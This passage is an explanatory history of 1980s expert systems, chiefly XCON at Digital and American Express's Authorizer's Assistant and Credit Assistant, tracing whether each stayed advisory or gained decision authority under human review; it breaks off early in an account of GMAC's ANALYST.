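# Which 1980s Expert Systems Reached Operational Use and Which Stayed Advisory

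## What an expert system was and how much it could be allowed to decide

An expert system is a computer program that applies explicit knowledge obtained from specialists, usually in the form of rules, to problems in their field. American universities began building such programs in the late 1960s. In the 1980s companies adopted them for tasks such as configuring computers, approving card purchases and finding faults in machinery. Some of these programs ran every working day and acted without human approval. Others ran every day but only gave advice, and many were never used outside the laboratory.

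The commercial boom was short. In October 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for a new kind of computer in which expert systems were important. Fear of falling behind then led to public funding elsewhere. Britain launched the Alvey programme, Europe launched ESPRIT, and the Pentagon's research agency began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, as Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* recounts. That same year, Chang, Melamud and Seabrook (1983), in *Expert Systems*, listed 41 systems and judged that only one, the program later known as XCON, had made a genuine commercial impact. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment in 1985 at about $1 billion. Start-ups sold software tools, and other firms sold expensive workstations for Lisp, the usual programming language of AI research. Butler Cox Foundation's *Expert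 Systems in Business* (1987) told managers that the technology was ready, but also passed on an American supplier's warning of an "AI winter". Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, noted that a market once forecast at $4 billion had turned out to be an order of magnitude smaller.

### Rules, and the program that applies them

Suppose a bank asks its best loan officer how she judges small personal loans, and boils the answer down to three rules:

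1. If the applicant has held the same job for two years and has missed no payment in the past year, then the applicant is a steady payer.
2. If the repayments would take less than a fifth of the applicant's monthly income, then the loan is affordable.
3. If the applicant is a steady payer and the loan is affordable, then recommend approval.

These rules are the knowledge base. A separate program, the inference engine, applies them. It contains nothing about loans, so with a different set of rules it could diagnose gearbox faults. *Knowledge Based Systems* (1985), a set of course slides, summarizes the approach as "Don't tell the program what to do, tell it what to know." An ordinary program of the time would have mixed the bank's policy with the instructions for carrying it out. Here, if the bank decides that a quarter of income is acceptable, someone changes one number in Rule 2.

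The engine can work through the rules in two directions. In forward chaining, it starts from the data. The bank's files show three years in the same job, no missed payments, and repayments at a tenth of income. Rule 1 applies, so the engine adds "steady payer" to the facts. Rule 2 also applies, so it adds "affordable". Now Rule 3 applies, and the engine recommends approval. It then stops because no other rule would add anything new.

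In backward chaining the engine starts from the question, here whether to recommend approval. Only Rule 3 can settle that, and it requires the applicant to be a steady payer, so the engine turns to Rule 1 and prompts the clerk for the missing facts. If the applicant missed a payment in March, Rule 1 fails. No other rule can classify her as a steady payer, so the engine cannot recommend approval and never prompts the clerk for her income.

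Forward chaining suits a task where the data arrive complete, like a purchase order, while backward chaining suits one where a person has to supply the facts. The builders of MYCIN, a program for choosing antibiotics, picked backward chaining for that reason. According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, they wanted doctors to be able to answer its questions mostly in single words. The choice also affects how much a system can be allowed to decide, because one that gets its facts by questioning someone has a person present in every case, whereas one that reads them from files or sensors could in principle run unattended.

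Most systems could also show their reasoning. When the program requests details of the applicant's job, a clerk can ask why, and the program displays Rule 1. Anyone who has to approve the output can check the steps as well as the result. Chang and colleagues report that many people in the field considered this ability to show reasoning the most important difference from conventional software.

Specialists mostly deal in likelihoods rather than certainties, so many expert systems attached numbers to their rules. PROSPECTOR, a program for mineral exploration, had a rule that the mineral hornblende altered throughout to another mineral, biotite, is strong evidence of a chemical change in the rock that often accompanies copper ore. Finding the altered mineral multiplies the odds of that chemical change by 320, and establishing its absence multiplies them by 0.001. If the odds were 1 to 100 beforehand,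 the finding raises them to 3.2 to 1, a probability of about 76 per cent. Someone still has to decide how high the probability must be before a company drills.

### Getting the rules out of people

Acquiring the knowledge was the slow part. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* reports that asking doctors to tell the team everything they knew was "totally useless", because they were not used to dissecting their own reasoning. The team succeeded by discussing particular difficult patients and pressing the doctors to justify each question and decision. It turned each justification into a rule, which the doctors could then read and criticise.

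*Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes much the same procedure in industry. The knowledge engineer, who interviews the specialists and designs the knowledge base, collects five to ten test cases and watches an expert solve some of them, because what experts do can differ from what they say they do. The engineer writes the method down in semi-formal language, then works through a case by following the text literally while the expert points out missing or wrong steps. Other experts then try the same cases, in case the first has peculiar habits. For Pride, a Xerox program that helped engineers design the paper path in copiers, the written method filled more than 20 closely typed pages, plus over 100 pages of appendixes, before anyone wrote any code. A large system took years to build, and Chang and colleagues estimated that a typical one cost perhaps a million dollars or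 more.

The procedure tended to miss the limits of the knowledge. Bobrow and colleagues say that the knowledge bases of the usual, narrowly focused systems often did not specify their own limits, and Senator counts unreliable results at the edge of a system's knowledge among the main reasons for later disappointment. For example, a farmer may be paid only twice a year. Rule 2 needs a monthly income, so the clerk enters last month's income, and the resulting recommendation looks like any other. A loan officer would probably notice the problem. If the program is to act alone, someone has to write more rules to identify such cases for referral, which means passing a case the program has not settled to another program or to a person.

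### Routine use is not decision authority

Some machines already acted without human approval before the 1980s. One was the autopilot, which Bobrow and colleagues use as an example of high performance without an explicit knowledge base. It was unclear whether organisations would also let a system act without approval when its rules stood in for a specialist's judgement.

Definitions from the period did not settle whether an expert system should advise or decide. The British Computer Society's specialist group, quoted by Chang and colleagues, described a system that can "offer intelligent advice or take an intelligent decision". These two roles are easily confused. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that a new computer at American Express would decide whether to approve unusual purchases. Butler Cox Foundation listed the same system, named Authoriser's Assistant, under ways of making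 experts more productive.

Any system can be classified by whether it was in routine use and whether it was advisory or had decision authority. Routine use means use in an organisation's ordinary work, as opposed to a demonstration or trial. An advisory system's output has no effect until a person accepts it, while the output of a system with decision authority takes effect unless a person intervenes.

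An expert system can be in routine use without having any authority to decide. Suppose a bank handles 40 loan applications a day. A clerk enters each one, the program prints a recommendation, and a loan officer reads it and signs or refuses to sign. After three years, every application has gone through the program, and the officer has agreed with it 97% of the time. But only the officer can approve a loan, so the bank lends nothing on a day when the officer is ill.

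The bank then lets the program's approval release the money for loans under £1,000, and the officer gets a list of those approvals in the evening. The rules and their error rate are the same as before, but the program now has decision authority over small loans.

An officer who agrees with the system 97 times in 100 may have stopped reading its output, which would make the arrangements with and without a signature more alike in practice than on paper. The signature still gives the bank a chance to check the output before acting on it. Without it, the bank mostly finds mistakes afterward, which for a loan means when the borrower misses a repayment some months later.

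Real banks were trying something like the first arrangement. Butler Cox Foundation describes pilot projects in several European countries where a system helped branch staff assess the risk of a personal loan and do the paperwork, and referred applications beyond the branch's powers to specialists at head office. The limit was on what the branch could decide, and the program enforced it.

Some cases are harder to classify because a system can have authority over one kind of answer but not the opposite kind. The same consultants describe organisations that used an expert system to screen job applicants. It removed the obviously unsuitable and left a shortlist. The consultants stress that the employer still made the decision, which is true of who got the job, but the program decided the outcome for any applicant it removed whose form nobody looked at again.

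### Five levels of authority

A plain division into advisory and authoritative systems hides a good deal, so it helps to split the range into five levels.

| Level | What the system does | What happens to the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration only | Solves test cases or old cases | Nobody acts on it |
| Advice on request | Answers when someone consults it | The user follows it or ignores it |
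| Draft that a person signs | Prepares a complete answer for each case | It takes effect once a person approves or corrects it |
| Automatic decisions with referral | Settles the cases its rules cover | Those decisions take effect, and the rest go to a person or another program |
| Automatic action | Adjusts a machine or process | The adjustment happens at once, unless a person overrides it |

Advice on request and drafts for signature are both advisory, but a draft carries more weight because the person starts from the system's answer and has to make an effort to depart from it. The largest step is from drafts to automatic decisions, because the system's output no longer needs anyone to act before it takes effect.

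A higher level does not mean heavier use or a better program. Expertax, which cost the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand about $1 million, was in routine use in most of the firm's American offices by 1987, but its role was advisory. General accounting and auditing staff used it to advise on the simpler tax problems. The level depends on how an organization uses a program, so it can change while the program stays the same. The invented bank, for example, moved its small loans up a level without changing any of the program's rules.

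### Four explanations and what each predicts

Four explanations could explain why some expert systems were allowed to decide more than others, and many cases fit more than one. The most useful cases for distinguishing between the explanations are those where they predict different outcomes.

The simplest explanation for how much a system could decide is that organisations let a program act alone where a mistake would do little harm, and have a person review its output where a mistake could be ruinous. If this is right, a program should have less authority the more harm its worst plausible error could do, and even a very accurate system should stay advisory if one error could kill somebody. A program that ran a dangerous process alone would be evidence against this explanation, and so would a harmless one that never got past giving advice.

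Perhaps, though, it mattered less how serious a mistake was than how easily people could detect it. A minor error that nobody notices can repeat for years, so it may be less tolerable than a serious one caught the same afternoon. On this account, authority should go to systems whose errors become obvious quickly, even when each error is serious.

In the example of the invented bank, the cost of errors and the ease of detecting them lead to opposite designs. Suppose a loan of £1,000 earns £100 in interest, so that a wrong approval can lose the bank £1,000 and a wrong refusal loses it £100. If the bank's priority is to limit the cost of errors, it should let the program refuse people automatically and have an officer check the approvals. But a wrong approval comes to light when the borrower stops paying, while a wrong refusal almost never does, because the applicant goes elsewhere and repays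 some other bank. If the priority is to detect errors, the bank should automate the approvals and have the officer check the refusals.

The third possible explanation is liability, meaning who could sue or punish whom. A firm that applies a program to its own orders or equipment mostly bears its own losses, whereas a hospital or an adviser must answer to outsiders. If liability matters, two tasks whose errors are equally damaging and equally visible should be treated differently when only one exposes the organisation to a court or a regulator. People should also still have to sign off on a system's output after everyone has stopped expecting them to change it, and a system's authority should shift when the law changes. But legal exposure can also be a reason to build a system. From October 1988, British financial firms had a legal duty to ensure that their staff followed good professional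 practice, and Butler Cox Foundation reports that National Westminster Investment Bank was developing an expert system to check every transaction against the rules. The software and hardware cost more than $500,000. A compliance officer would still examine whatever the system flagged.

The last explanation is the cost of upkeep and integration, which means connecting a system to the data, machines and working routine it depends on. Gill attributes the long-term disuse of many early systems mainly to managerial problems, such as users who did not accept them, developers who left and awkward handovers to maintenance, rather than to technical or economic failure. That is evidence about routine use. To explain authority as well, we have to add that a program cannot act alone, however much anyone trusts it, if it waits for a clerk to type in the facts and prints its answer on paper. If this explanation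 is right, well-connected systems with permanent maintenance staff should act on their own even where errors are fairly serious, and isolated ones should stay advisory even where errors are trivial. In the invented bank, the program would start releasing money soon after somebody connected it to the accounts, with no change in the rules, the size of the loans or the law.

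## How XCON came to configure Digital's computer orders

In the 1970s, Digital Equipment Corporation let each customer put together a system from a long list of parts, while most computer makers sold a few standard systems with limited options. The list for Digital's VAX-11/780 had about 400 components, and a typical machine contained about 90, including cabinets and cables. Few orders were alike, so for each one someone had to work out whether the parts would function together and where they went.

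At Digital, technical editors configured orders in the plants where the company assembled and tested its machines. Polit explains in *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside Digital, that they checked each order for combinations that would not work, then wrote instructions for the technicians who built the system. The work was a bottleneck, and Digital had tried and failed several times to write a program for it. An expert system called R1, known at Digital as XCON, eventually did the job.

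John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon University began work on XCON in December 1978, at first without any money from Digital. In *The Formative Years*, he recalls that the manager responsible wanted to believe in the idea, but not enough to fund it, so he offered to build a demonstration. He learned the basics from a Digital engineer and two manuals, and after about three months' work he had a program of some 250 rules that could configure simple orders. About 60 people at Digital saw it in April 1979. None was convinced that it could ever handle really complex orders, but Digital agreed to support the next stage.

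McDermott was also lucky to start with the VAX. Digital had a more serious problem with the PDP-11, an earlier line of computers with more than ten times as many components and vaguer constraints on how to combine them. The two sides chose to begin with the VAX because it was a smaller problem. McDermott thinks that if they had started with the PDP-11, Digital would probably never have adopted R1.

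### From a list of parts to a set of diagrams

R1 took a customer's order, added any necessary parts the customer had left out, and determined where each part went. It then produced diagrams of this arrangement, which the technician followed when putting the machine together.

Configuring an order required facts about the components as well as rules for combining them. McDermott's *R1* (1980), a technical report from the spring after the program went into use, counts 420 components with about eight relevant properties each, such as voltage or number of ports, for a total of over 3,300 facts. McDermott also extracted 480 configuration rules from Digital's specialists, many of which nobody had written down. Of these, 96 determine when R1 starts a subtask, and the other 384 determine how it extends a partial configuration.

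R1 works by forward chaining, since the whole order is available at the start. Suppose a customer orders seven disk drives and nine tape drives. Eight of the tape drives are "slaves", which have to be attached to a "master", and the ninth is the only master. The order also includes one adaptor for the massbus, the connection that these drives use, and two for the unibus, which serves other devices. The order is invented, but the limits in the following steps are the ones McDermott gives:

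1. A master can serve at most seven slaves, and there are eight. R1 adds a formatter, a part that turns one of the slaves into a second master.
2. One massbus can take up to eight disk drives and master tape drives. There are now seven disk drives and two masters, so R1 adds a second massbus adaptor.
3. Together with the two unibus adaptors, that makes four adaptors. Any more than three require an expansion cabinet, so R1 adds the cabinet.
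4. With two massbuses, R1 can keep disks and tapes apart. It assigns the seven disk drives to one and the two masters to the other.

So one tape drive too many has added a cabinet to the order. R1 always deals with the slaves first to avoid backtracking. If it had begun by assigning the disk drives and the original master, they would have fitted exactly on one massbus, but R1 would have had to redo the assignment once it reached the slaves and created a second master.

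McDermott had expected R1 to do a lot of backtracking, which means going back to undo earlier steps. He originally planned for some rules to propose a placement and for others to test it and reject the bad ones. He found that he didn't need the tests, because R1 could take the components in an order that, with enough knowledge at each step, made every placement acceptable the first time. This greatly reduced the work. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible rules to apply next at each one. That allows 3<sup>1,000</sup> different routes, a number with 478 digits, and R1 normally followed just one.

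Often several rules applied at once and it didn't matter which went first. When the order did matter, R1 relied on a convention of OPS4, the programming language McDermott wrote it in. If one rule matched everything that another did and more, the more specific rule went first. So when an expert supplied an exception, McDermott could add it as a new rule without changing the general one.

One subtask, placing circuit boards called unibus modules, sometimes took several attempts. The modules plug into backplanes, which are rows of slots inside a box. The best sequence for them depends on how urgently the processor must respond to each module and how fast the module transfers data. But the modules also have to fit. A box holds five four-slot backplanes. A nine-slot backplane can usually replace two of these, but not the second and third, because those draw power from different regulators and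 all the modules in a backplane must use the same one. If the next module in the sequence needed more room than was left, R1 had to either leave slots empty or depart from the best sequence. It occasionally had to generate a few candidate sequences before it found one that worked.

McDermott gives an English version of one of the rules for this subtask, slightly shortened here. The rule applies when R1 is putting unibus modules into backplanes and the next module it has picked is a multiplexer for connecting terminals that has no panel space yet. There must also be a backplane of the right type with enough free slots, and its position and load must be known. R1 should then check the cabinet for panel space before it commits the multiplexer to a slot. If there is too little, R1 must either try a different module next or move the remaining modules to another cabinet, adding one if the order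 includes no other.

R1 finished a subtask when none of the rules for it applied any longer, and it did not test the result. This worked as long as the rules were correct and complete. If a rule was wrong or missing, R1 would produce a faulty diagram without flagging it, and people had to find the mistake themselves.

### Fifty orders and six experts

After the demonstration, McDermott guessed that R1 had about half the knowledge it needed. He suggested that an adequate version might take four or five months, and this suggestion, in his words, "somehow became a commitment". He had until the end of September 1979 to deliver a program that configured at least 75% of orders correctly and that people could easily correct when it failed. He met the deadline with a day and a half to spare.

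In those months he ran orders through R1 and discussed each fault in the output with the expert who found it. MYCIN's builders had done much the same with difficult patients. One fault could lead to several new rules, because the discussion usually brought up related situations. By September R1 had about 750 rules, three times as many as in April. The original third covered the basic task, and the rest handled special cases.

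Digital then tested whether R1 was expert enough to replace human experts. In October and November 1979 it gave R1 the 50 most recently booked orders, and a team of six experts examined the results. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the others. After each batch of ten, McDermott corrected the faulty rules, an engineer at Digital corrected the component data, and R1 ran the failed orders again along with the next batch.

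The experts found 12 mistakes, but it is not entirely clear how many orders these affected. If R1 made 12 mistakes in 50 orders, as McDermott wrote in 1981, then at most 12 orders came out wrong and R1 got at least 76% right on the first attempt, almost exactly what he had promised. But *R1*, a shorter conference paper that describes the program as of June 1980, refers to 12 pieces of faulty knowledge, and a single faulty rule could have spoiled several orders. The program was also corrected between batches, so the 50 orders did not all test the same version.

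The mistakes were less serious than their number suggests, because all but two involved finer details than the people who normally configured systems worked out. The six experts thought R1 would probably do a better job than those people, because people's attention lapses. That is plausible, but it was the experts' opinion, not a test result. McDermott reports no trial in which technical editors configured the same 50 orders and had their work checked.

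Digital concluded that at least one of its plants should start using R1 regularly and that others should follow as soon as possible. People at the company expected R1 to get at least 90% of orders right soon.

### The technical editor becomes a supervisor

Digital had found that R1 could take the place of a human expert, but it still had an expert check R1's work. From January 1980 the technical editor for the VAX-11/780 served as R1's "supervisor", examining its diagrams and passing the correct ones to the technicians for assembly. If errors in the component data had made a diagram wrong, the supervisor told the engineer who kept the database. Problems with the rules went to McDermott, who fixed them on his monthly visits.

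By June, R1 had configured over 500 orders, so it was in routine use. It was still advisory on the scale of authority set out earlier, because it produced drafts for a person to sign.

Digital chose this arrangement partly out of distrust, but also because it wanted to disturb its existing process as little as possible and wanted R1's knowledge to grow. The supervisor's check kept a person at the plant who knew how to configure a VAX, and it protected against bad diagrams. Each fault the supervisor found could also become a new rule, so the check was one of Digital's main ways of improving the program.

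By the end of 1980 all of Digital's assembly plants in the United States were using R1, and Digital had introduced a form for reporting problems. From May to December the supervisors filled one in for about 40% of the orders that R1 processed. The engineer in charge of the component data looked at each report and decided whether R1 had really made a mistake, and if so why. The problems fell fairly evenly into five classes:

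- The database described a component incorrectly.
- R1 had an incorrect rule.
- R1 lacked a rule that it needed.
- Someone had entered the order incorrectly.
- The person reporting the problem was confused, and R1's configuration was right.

The 40% figure is therefore the share of orders with a reported problem, not R1's error rate. If each class accounted for about a fifth of the reports, each affected roughly 8% of orders. R1's rules and data were at fault in the first three classes, or about 24% of orders. Another 8% went wrong before R1 started work, and in the last 8% nothing was wrong. These rough figures include only the problems that a supervisor noticed. Supervisors may have approved some incorrect diagrams, since they sometimes objected to correct ones.

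Many people at Digital were disturbed by how badly R1 was doing. But its 12 mistakes in 50 orders during the validation also come to 24%, so on this estimate R1 was doing about as well as it had then. The expectation that correcting those 12 mistakes would quickly take it to 90% had been wrong. McDermott's explanation is that R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. Its work was also getting harder, because the average order became considerably more complex in the first half of 1980 and Digital's staff extended R1 to a second machine, the VAX-11/750, in October.

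By December, R1 had about 100 new rules to supply knowledge that the reports had shown it lacked.

### Parts that the customer had not ordered

In July 1980 a manager at one of the plants complained that R1 was adding missing parts to incomplete orders, though it was doing so correctly. The complaint shocked McDermott, because adding those parts was one of the main reasons for building the program.

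About 20% of orders arrived incomplete. The plant assembled as much of each incomplete order as it could without adding anything, and meanwhile asked the customer whether Digital should add the missing parts or ship the leftover ones as spares. R1's diagrams showed the machine with the missing parts already added, so the plant could use them to identify incomplete orders, but the technicians couldn't build from them.

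McDermott and two colleagues at Digital changed R1 so that it configured an incomplete order twice. The first pass added parts as before and recorded which items on the order had required them. The second pass left those items out and configured the rest. In the invented order above, the eighth slave tape drive would cause the first pass to add a formatter, a massbus adaptor and a cabinet. The second pass would leave that drive out. The remaining seven slaves need only the one master, which fits on a single massbus with the seven disk drives. Technicians could then start building while someone asked the customer about the eighth drive.

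The change required about 50 rules and less than a month of one person's work. R1 could still work out what an order lacked, but the customer, rather than R1, now decided whether to add it. None of the four explanations of authority fits this case very well. R1's additions were technically right, and anyone could see them on the diagram. But the right answer depended on what the customer wanted, which was not in R1's data, so better configuration rules would not have helped.

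The plant next made a similar request, for R1 to follow special configuration guidelines. A group at Digital wrote these for customers who ordered many nearly identical systems for a particular purpose, but R1 assumed typical use and could not follow them. In October and November 1980, the team at Carnegie-Mellon added about 100 rules that detect when a customer's requirement applies and adjust the configuration to satisfy it. By the end of the year, people could overrule R1's ordinary rules in advance by giving it special requirements, or reject a diagram afterwards.

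### Who checked XCON after 1980

Digital took over all further work on the program in January 1981. By then McDermott was writing of its "newfound reliability", but he worried about how the company would treat it. He thought some of R1's supporters saw it as an ordinary program that could eventually be finished and free of bugs, whereas he saw it as an expert, and experts make occasional mistakes throughout their careers. He had persuaded people that R1 needed a long apprenticeship, but he was less sure they had accepted that it would still make mistakes afterwards. He wondered whether Digital, or any large corporation, would be "emotionally prepared" to give much responsibility to a program it knew to be fallible.

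Digital gave XCON more work. Polit reported in 1984 that it configured the orders for all VAX-11 computers made in the United States and some orders for other machines. He called it dependable and an integral part of manufacturing, but he gave no error rate and did not say whether anyone still checked its diagrams.

Former technical editors still served as reviewers and mentors, watching XCON's output and reporting gaps in its knowledge, according to KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, a history that draws on a 1984 retrospective by McDermott and Judith Bachant of Digital. By then XCON had processed tens of thousands of orders. With that much experience, missing and incorrect rules could become rare, according to KubeDojo, but missing component descriptions remained a problem because Digital kept changing its products.

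This is good evidence that people continued to review XCON's work, but it doesn't settle how much authority XCON had. Editors may have read every diagram before assembly, as in 1980, in which case XCON was still producing drafts, only many more of them. Or they may have read only a selection, or the cases that caused trouble, while technicians built the rest straight from XCON's diagrams. XCON would then have had decision authority over most orders, even though the same people were reviewing its output and sending in the same kind of report. KubeDojo does not distinguish between these two arrangements. It is certain only that XCON began as an advisory system.

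### What the savings figures count

Time reported that XCON configured almost every Digital computer system and saved the company $25 million a year. Another figure in circulation is $40 million a year. Time gives no source or breakdown for its number, and other parts of its account are also doubtful. It says XCON went into operation in 1981, a year after McDermott says the factory began using it regularly. It also describes XCON as an aid for salesmen choosing parts, which better fits XSEL, a companion program that helped draw up orders and passed them to XCON. KubeDojo leaves out any savings figure because, it says, the story doesn't need an unverified claim about returns.

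A figure like $25 million could be gross or net. The group Digital set up to maintain and extend the program had 12 people in its first year, and a gross figure would not subtract their pay. The figure could also cover XCON alone or several programs together. *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, a retrospective by members of the company's team, describes a decade of building a core of configuration systems, and it would be hard to separate the value of one from that of the others.

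XCON could have saved Digital a good deal of money even with an editor checking each order, so the savings don't prove that it worked without supervision. Its diagrams were far more detailed than the earlier hand-drawn ones, which helped the technicians. It also identified incomplete orders, about a fifth of the total, before anyone tried to build them. By June 1980 Digital's sales organisation had begun running orders through the program on the day they were booked, when a salesperson could still ring the customer about a missing part. If the technical editors no longer had to read every diagram, some of the savings presumably came from their time as well.

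## How credit decisions were divided between rules and people

XCON began by drafting configurations for people to approve, and it may never have done more than that. American Express's expert system for judging unusual card charges, the Authorizer's Assistant (AA), went further. In descriptions from the late 1980s, it recommended a decision to an employee, but by 1992 it was settling some of these charges by itself.

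When a cardholder paid for something, the merchant sent a request to American Express, where a mainframe ran the credit authorization system. According to Kingston (1989), in *Commercial Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, the mainframe processed most transactions with no human involvement, so most charges never reached AA. The rest went to authorizers, employees who decided whether to accept a charge. In these cases, the cardholder typically had not paid for earlier purchases, or the size or frequency of the charges suggested fraud.

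American Express therefore already used a computer to decide most charges before it had an expert system. The question with AA was whether a program could also judge the exceptions.

### A $5,000 rug

Time gave the example of a $5,000 Oriental rug bought by someone who usually spends carefully. By 1992 such a purchase would have gone through roughly these steps:

1. The rug dealer asks for authorization. The charge is far larger than usual for this account, so the mainframe refers it to AA.
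2. AA retrieves the cardholder's past transactions and other information, and applies rules that its builders took from experienced authorizers.
3. If the rules settle the case, the answer goes back to the dealer without any authorizer having seen the request.
4. If they don't, an authorizer receives the case with an assessment of the cardholder's creditworthiness and a recommendation to grant or decline the charge. Another screen lists the conclusions behind the recommendation and the company policy that justifies each one.
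5. The authorizer can question the cardholder by telephone, using a series of polite questions that AA supplies, and then decides.

*The Credit Assistant* (Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson, 1992) describes the third step. Two of its writers worked for American Express and one for the software company Inference. Kingston describes the authorizer's screens and questions.

Referring a charge when in doubt had little downside, because it went to an authorizer who would have handled it anyway. AA could review an account unattended, but a person still had to telephone the cardholder when the decision depended on the cardholder's answers.

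### From recommending to deciding

Kingston leaves out the third step. In his account, AA only makes a recommendation, and the authorizer decides. Time, however, wrote that the computer itself would decide whether to approve the rug purchase. Both were describing a system that was new or not yet fully in service. Kingston's article appeared in July 1989, but in it he still expected full deployment "during 1988", so he must have relied on older information.

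The 1992 paper is better evidence because the company's own staff were describing a system in production. Dzierzanowski and colleagues write that AA handled the charges that the mainframe referred, and that any it did not resolve automatically went to an authorizer with advice. They add that systems like AA allowed the company to automate many decisions that employees would previously have made.

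AA probably began by drafting decisions for a person to approve, and later decided some charges automatically and referred others. The company planned the same sequence for its next expert system, which was to give advice first and make some decisions later. But AA may have settled a few charges from the start, as Time suggested. Dzierzanowski and colleagues don't give a date for the change or say what share of the referred charges AA settled.

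They also don't say whether AA could decline a charge automatically or only approve one. This matters because AA lacked common sense. Kingston notes that it could make no allowance for a cardholder who explained that it was winter and his wife had just had a baby prematurely. Such a program will tend to be too strict, but this does little harm if it can only approve charges and a person considers all the likely refusals.

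AA also couldn't draw inferences from the name of a shop or restaurant, which could make it too lenient. Suppose a stolen card is used for three modest charges in one afternoon, all at camera shops. An authorizer might recognise the names and suspect that someone was buying goods to resell, but AA would process the charges only as three amounts that the account could easily cover. An authorizer reading AA's recommendation could catch the mistake before the thief left the shop, but if AA approved the charges itself, the company would probably find out when the cardholder complained about the bill.

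*AI at AmEx*, in Dr. Dobb's, reported that AA did the work of 700 authorizers and saved an estimated tens of millions of dollars. As with XCON's savings, neither figure measures how much the program decided. If AA's advice let 700 people handle charges that had previously needed 1,400, it would be doing the work of 700 authorizers even though people still decided every charge.

### What counted as a correct decision

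Kingston reports that in validation tests, AA authorized 96.5% of transactions correctly, while human authorizers averaged 85%. AA was also much faster on most transactions. McDermott had no such comparison for XCON.

However, Kingston doesn't define a correct decision, and Dzierzanowski and colleagues don't mention the test. American Express cared whether cardholders eventually paid, but it could have checked this only for charges it had approved, because declined charges are never billed.

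American Express could instead have asked its best authorizers to judge each case. AA's rules came from experienced authorizers, so this test would have measured how closely AA and ordinary authorizers each matched the kind of people AA was modelled on. AA should do well on such a test. The result would be useful to a company that wanted every charge treated as its best staff would treat it, but it wouldn't show that AA was better than those staff.

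"Correct" may instead have meant in line with company policy, in which case AA's lack of common sense might not have counted against it. An authorizer who bent the rules for the father of a premature baby would have made a mistake, and AA would have been right to decline the charge.

Kingston also doesn't break down the errors behind the 96.5% figure into wrong approvals, which could leave the company with unpaid bills, and wrong refusals, which would embarrass good customers in front of a shopkeeper. He thanks an employee of Inference, whose software American Express used to build AA, so the figures may have come from the vendor. They are reasonable evidence that AA was more consistent than the average authorizer, but they don't show how often AA could safely decide alone.

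### From 1988 to at least 2003

Accounts differ on when AA entered service. Dzierzanowski and colleagues date its production use throughout the United States to November 1989. In *American Express Authorizer's Assistant* (Hernandez 2001), Marilyn Stark, the American Express director in charge of the system, says it went into production in the last quarter of 1988.

Both dates could be right if AA started on part of the business in 1988 and reached the whole country a year later. The head of MindBox, the successor to Inference, told Hernandez that AA originally covered only the Green card. American Express also introduced its next expert system in stages, at one operating centre in August 1991 and nationwide that December. But neither source gives this explanation, and Kingston had expected AA to be fully deployed in 1988, so either the rollout was late or "fully" meant less than the whole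 country.

AA long outlasted the expert systems boom of the 1980s. By 2001 it ran on an ordinary IBM computer instead of a specialised Lisp machine. By then it covered all the company's cards at home and abroad, and five people maintained it. Stark said that it had run around the clock since 1988 and that the original rules were still in production. The core had over 3,000 rules and the whole system about 35,000, compared with 520 in the first prototype. Hernandez describes AA as still handling the small percentage of requests that needed human attention.

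The next record of AA is from April 2003, when Jack Gray, who had worked on it since the mid-1980s, wrote to a mailing list for Lisp programmers. His team had to reassess the whole system, and he expected pressure to rewrite it in another language. jjwiseman (2003) reproduces part of the message in a blog post, *Authorization Assistance*, but doesn't say how the reassessment ended.

American Express later turned to machine learning, in which a program derives its own criteria from past data. According to Koetsier's *How American Express uses AI to automate 8 billion decisions*, in 2015 the company began using AI for every risk decision. Some form of referral to people continued, though. Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at American Express* describes how the company sets thresholds for holding suspicious transactions for human review, weighing the probability of fraud against the annoyance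 to customers.

### A control panel for authority

AA judged single charges while a shopper waited. The company's next expert system, the Credit Assistant, helped with accounts that might stay under review for weeks. Statistical models flagged accounts that looked risky, for instance because of late payments, and queued them for credit analysts. When an analyst opened a case, the Credit Assistant examined the account, highlighted what was interesting and recommended an action. Recommendations ranged from looking again in several weeks to cancelling the card.

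The program had to keep track of what people had already done, because different analysts might review the same account a dozen or more times before anyone resolved it. If the Credit Assistant recommended asking a cardholder for more financial information and the analyst telephoned but got no answer, the program helped the analyst choose between sending a letter, sending a fax and calling again later. It also set the date when the account should return to the queue. Its advice depended on the state of the account, the company's past experience with the cardholder and the law where the cardholder lived, since a collection method that was legal in Minnesota might be illegal in Maine.

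Before the Credit Assistant, a case took an average of 22 mainframe transactions to resolve. With it, a single transaction could review the data, add notes to the account and give advice. Dr. Dobb's reports an estimated 20% gain in productivity and savings of at least $1.4 million a year.

American Express gave the Credit Assistant a control panel that let managers change how much it could decide. When there were unexpectedly many cases, a manager could let the program resolve certain kinds of them without human intervention.

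For example, suppose an office's analysts can review 1,000 accounts a day, and one day 1,300 arrive. About 400 are mild cases where the program would recommend only another look in three weeks. The manager lets the program act on those recommendations itself, which leaves about 900 cases for the analysts. When the backlog is gone, she withdraws the permission. The numbers and the choice of cases are invented, because Dzierzanowski and colleagues don't say which kinds of case a manager could hand over.

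In this example, the rules, the accounts and the law are the same on Monday as on any other day. A wrong recommendation would cost just as much and be just as hard to notice, and the program has the same connections to the company's data. Under all four explanations, the program should therefore have the same authority as before. The difference is that an hour an analyst spends on a mild case is now an hour taken from a serious one. If the program doesn't decide, an analyst may also have to hurry through 1,300 cases instead of considering each one carefully.

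Managers could change the program's authority faster than anyone could change its rules. Dzierzanowski and colleagues list the control panel as one of the system's strengths and the mainframe's release procedures as one of its weaknesses, because those procedures made it difficult to change the knowledge base quickly. If a rule was found to be faulty on a busy day, the quickest remedy was probably to send the affected cases back to people.

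It is unclear how much managers had used the panel by 1992. The paper presents it as an existing feature, but also says that the program would decide some cases on its own as scheduled enhancements arrived. American Express designed the Credit Assistant to move between advising and deciding, but managers may have had few decisions to hand over to it at first.

### Credit for a car dealer

American Express automated decisions about single purchases and personal accounts. General Motors Acceptance Corporation (GMAC), the carmaker's finance company, used an expert system called ANALYST for much larger loans to car dealers. Dealers used the loans to stock their showrooms and had to repay them promptly as they sold the cars. A credit analyst reviewed each dealer's finances at least once a year, which took six or seven hours on average.

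Hutson, in *ANALYST*, illustrates the program's reasoning with a dealer who has enough used cars for 73 days of sales:

1. ANALYST classifies the 73-day supply as an overstock of used cars.
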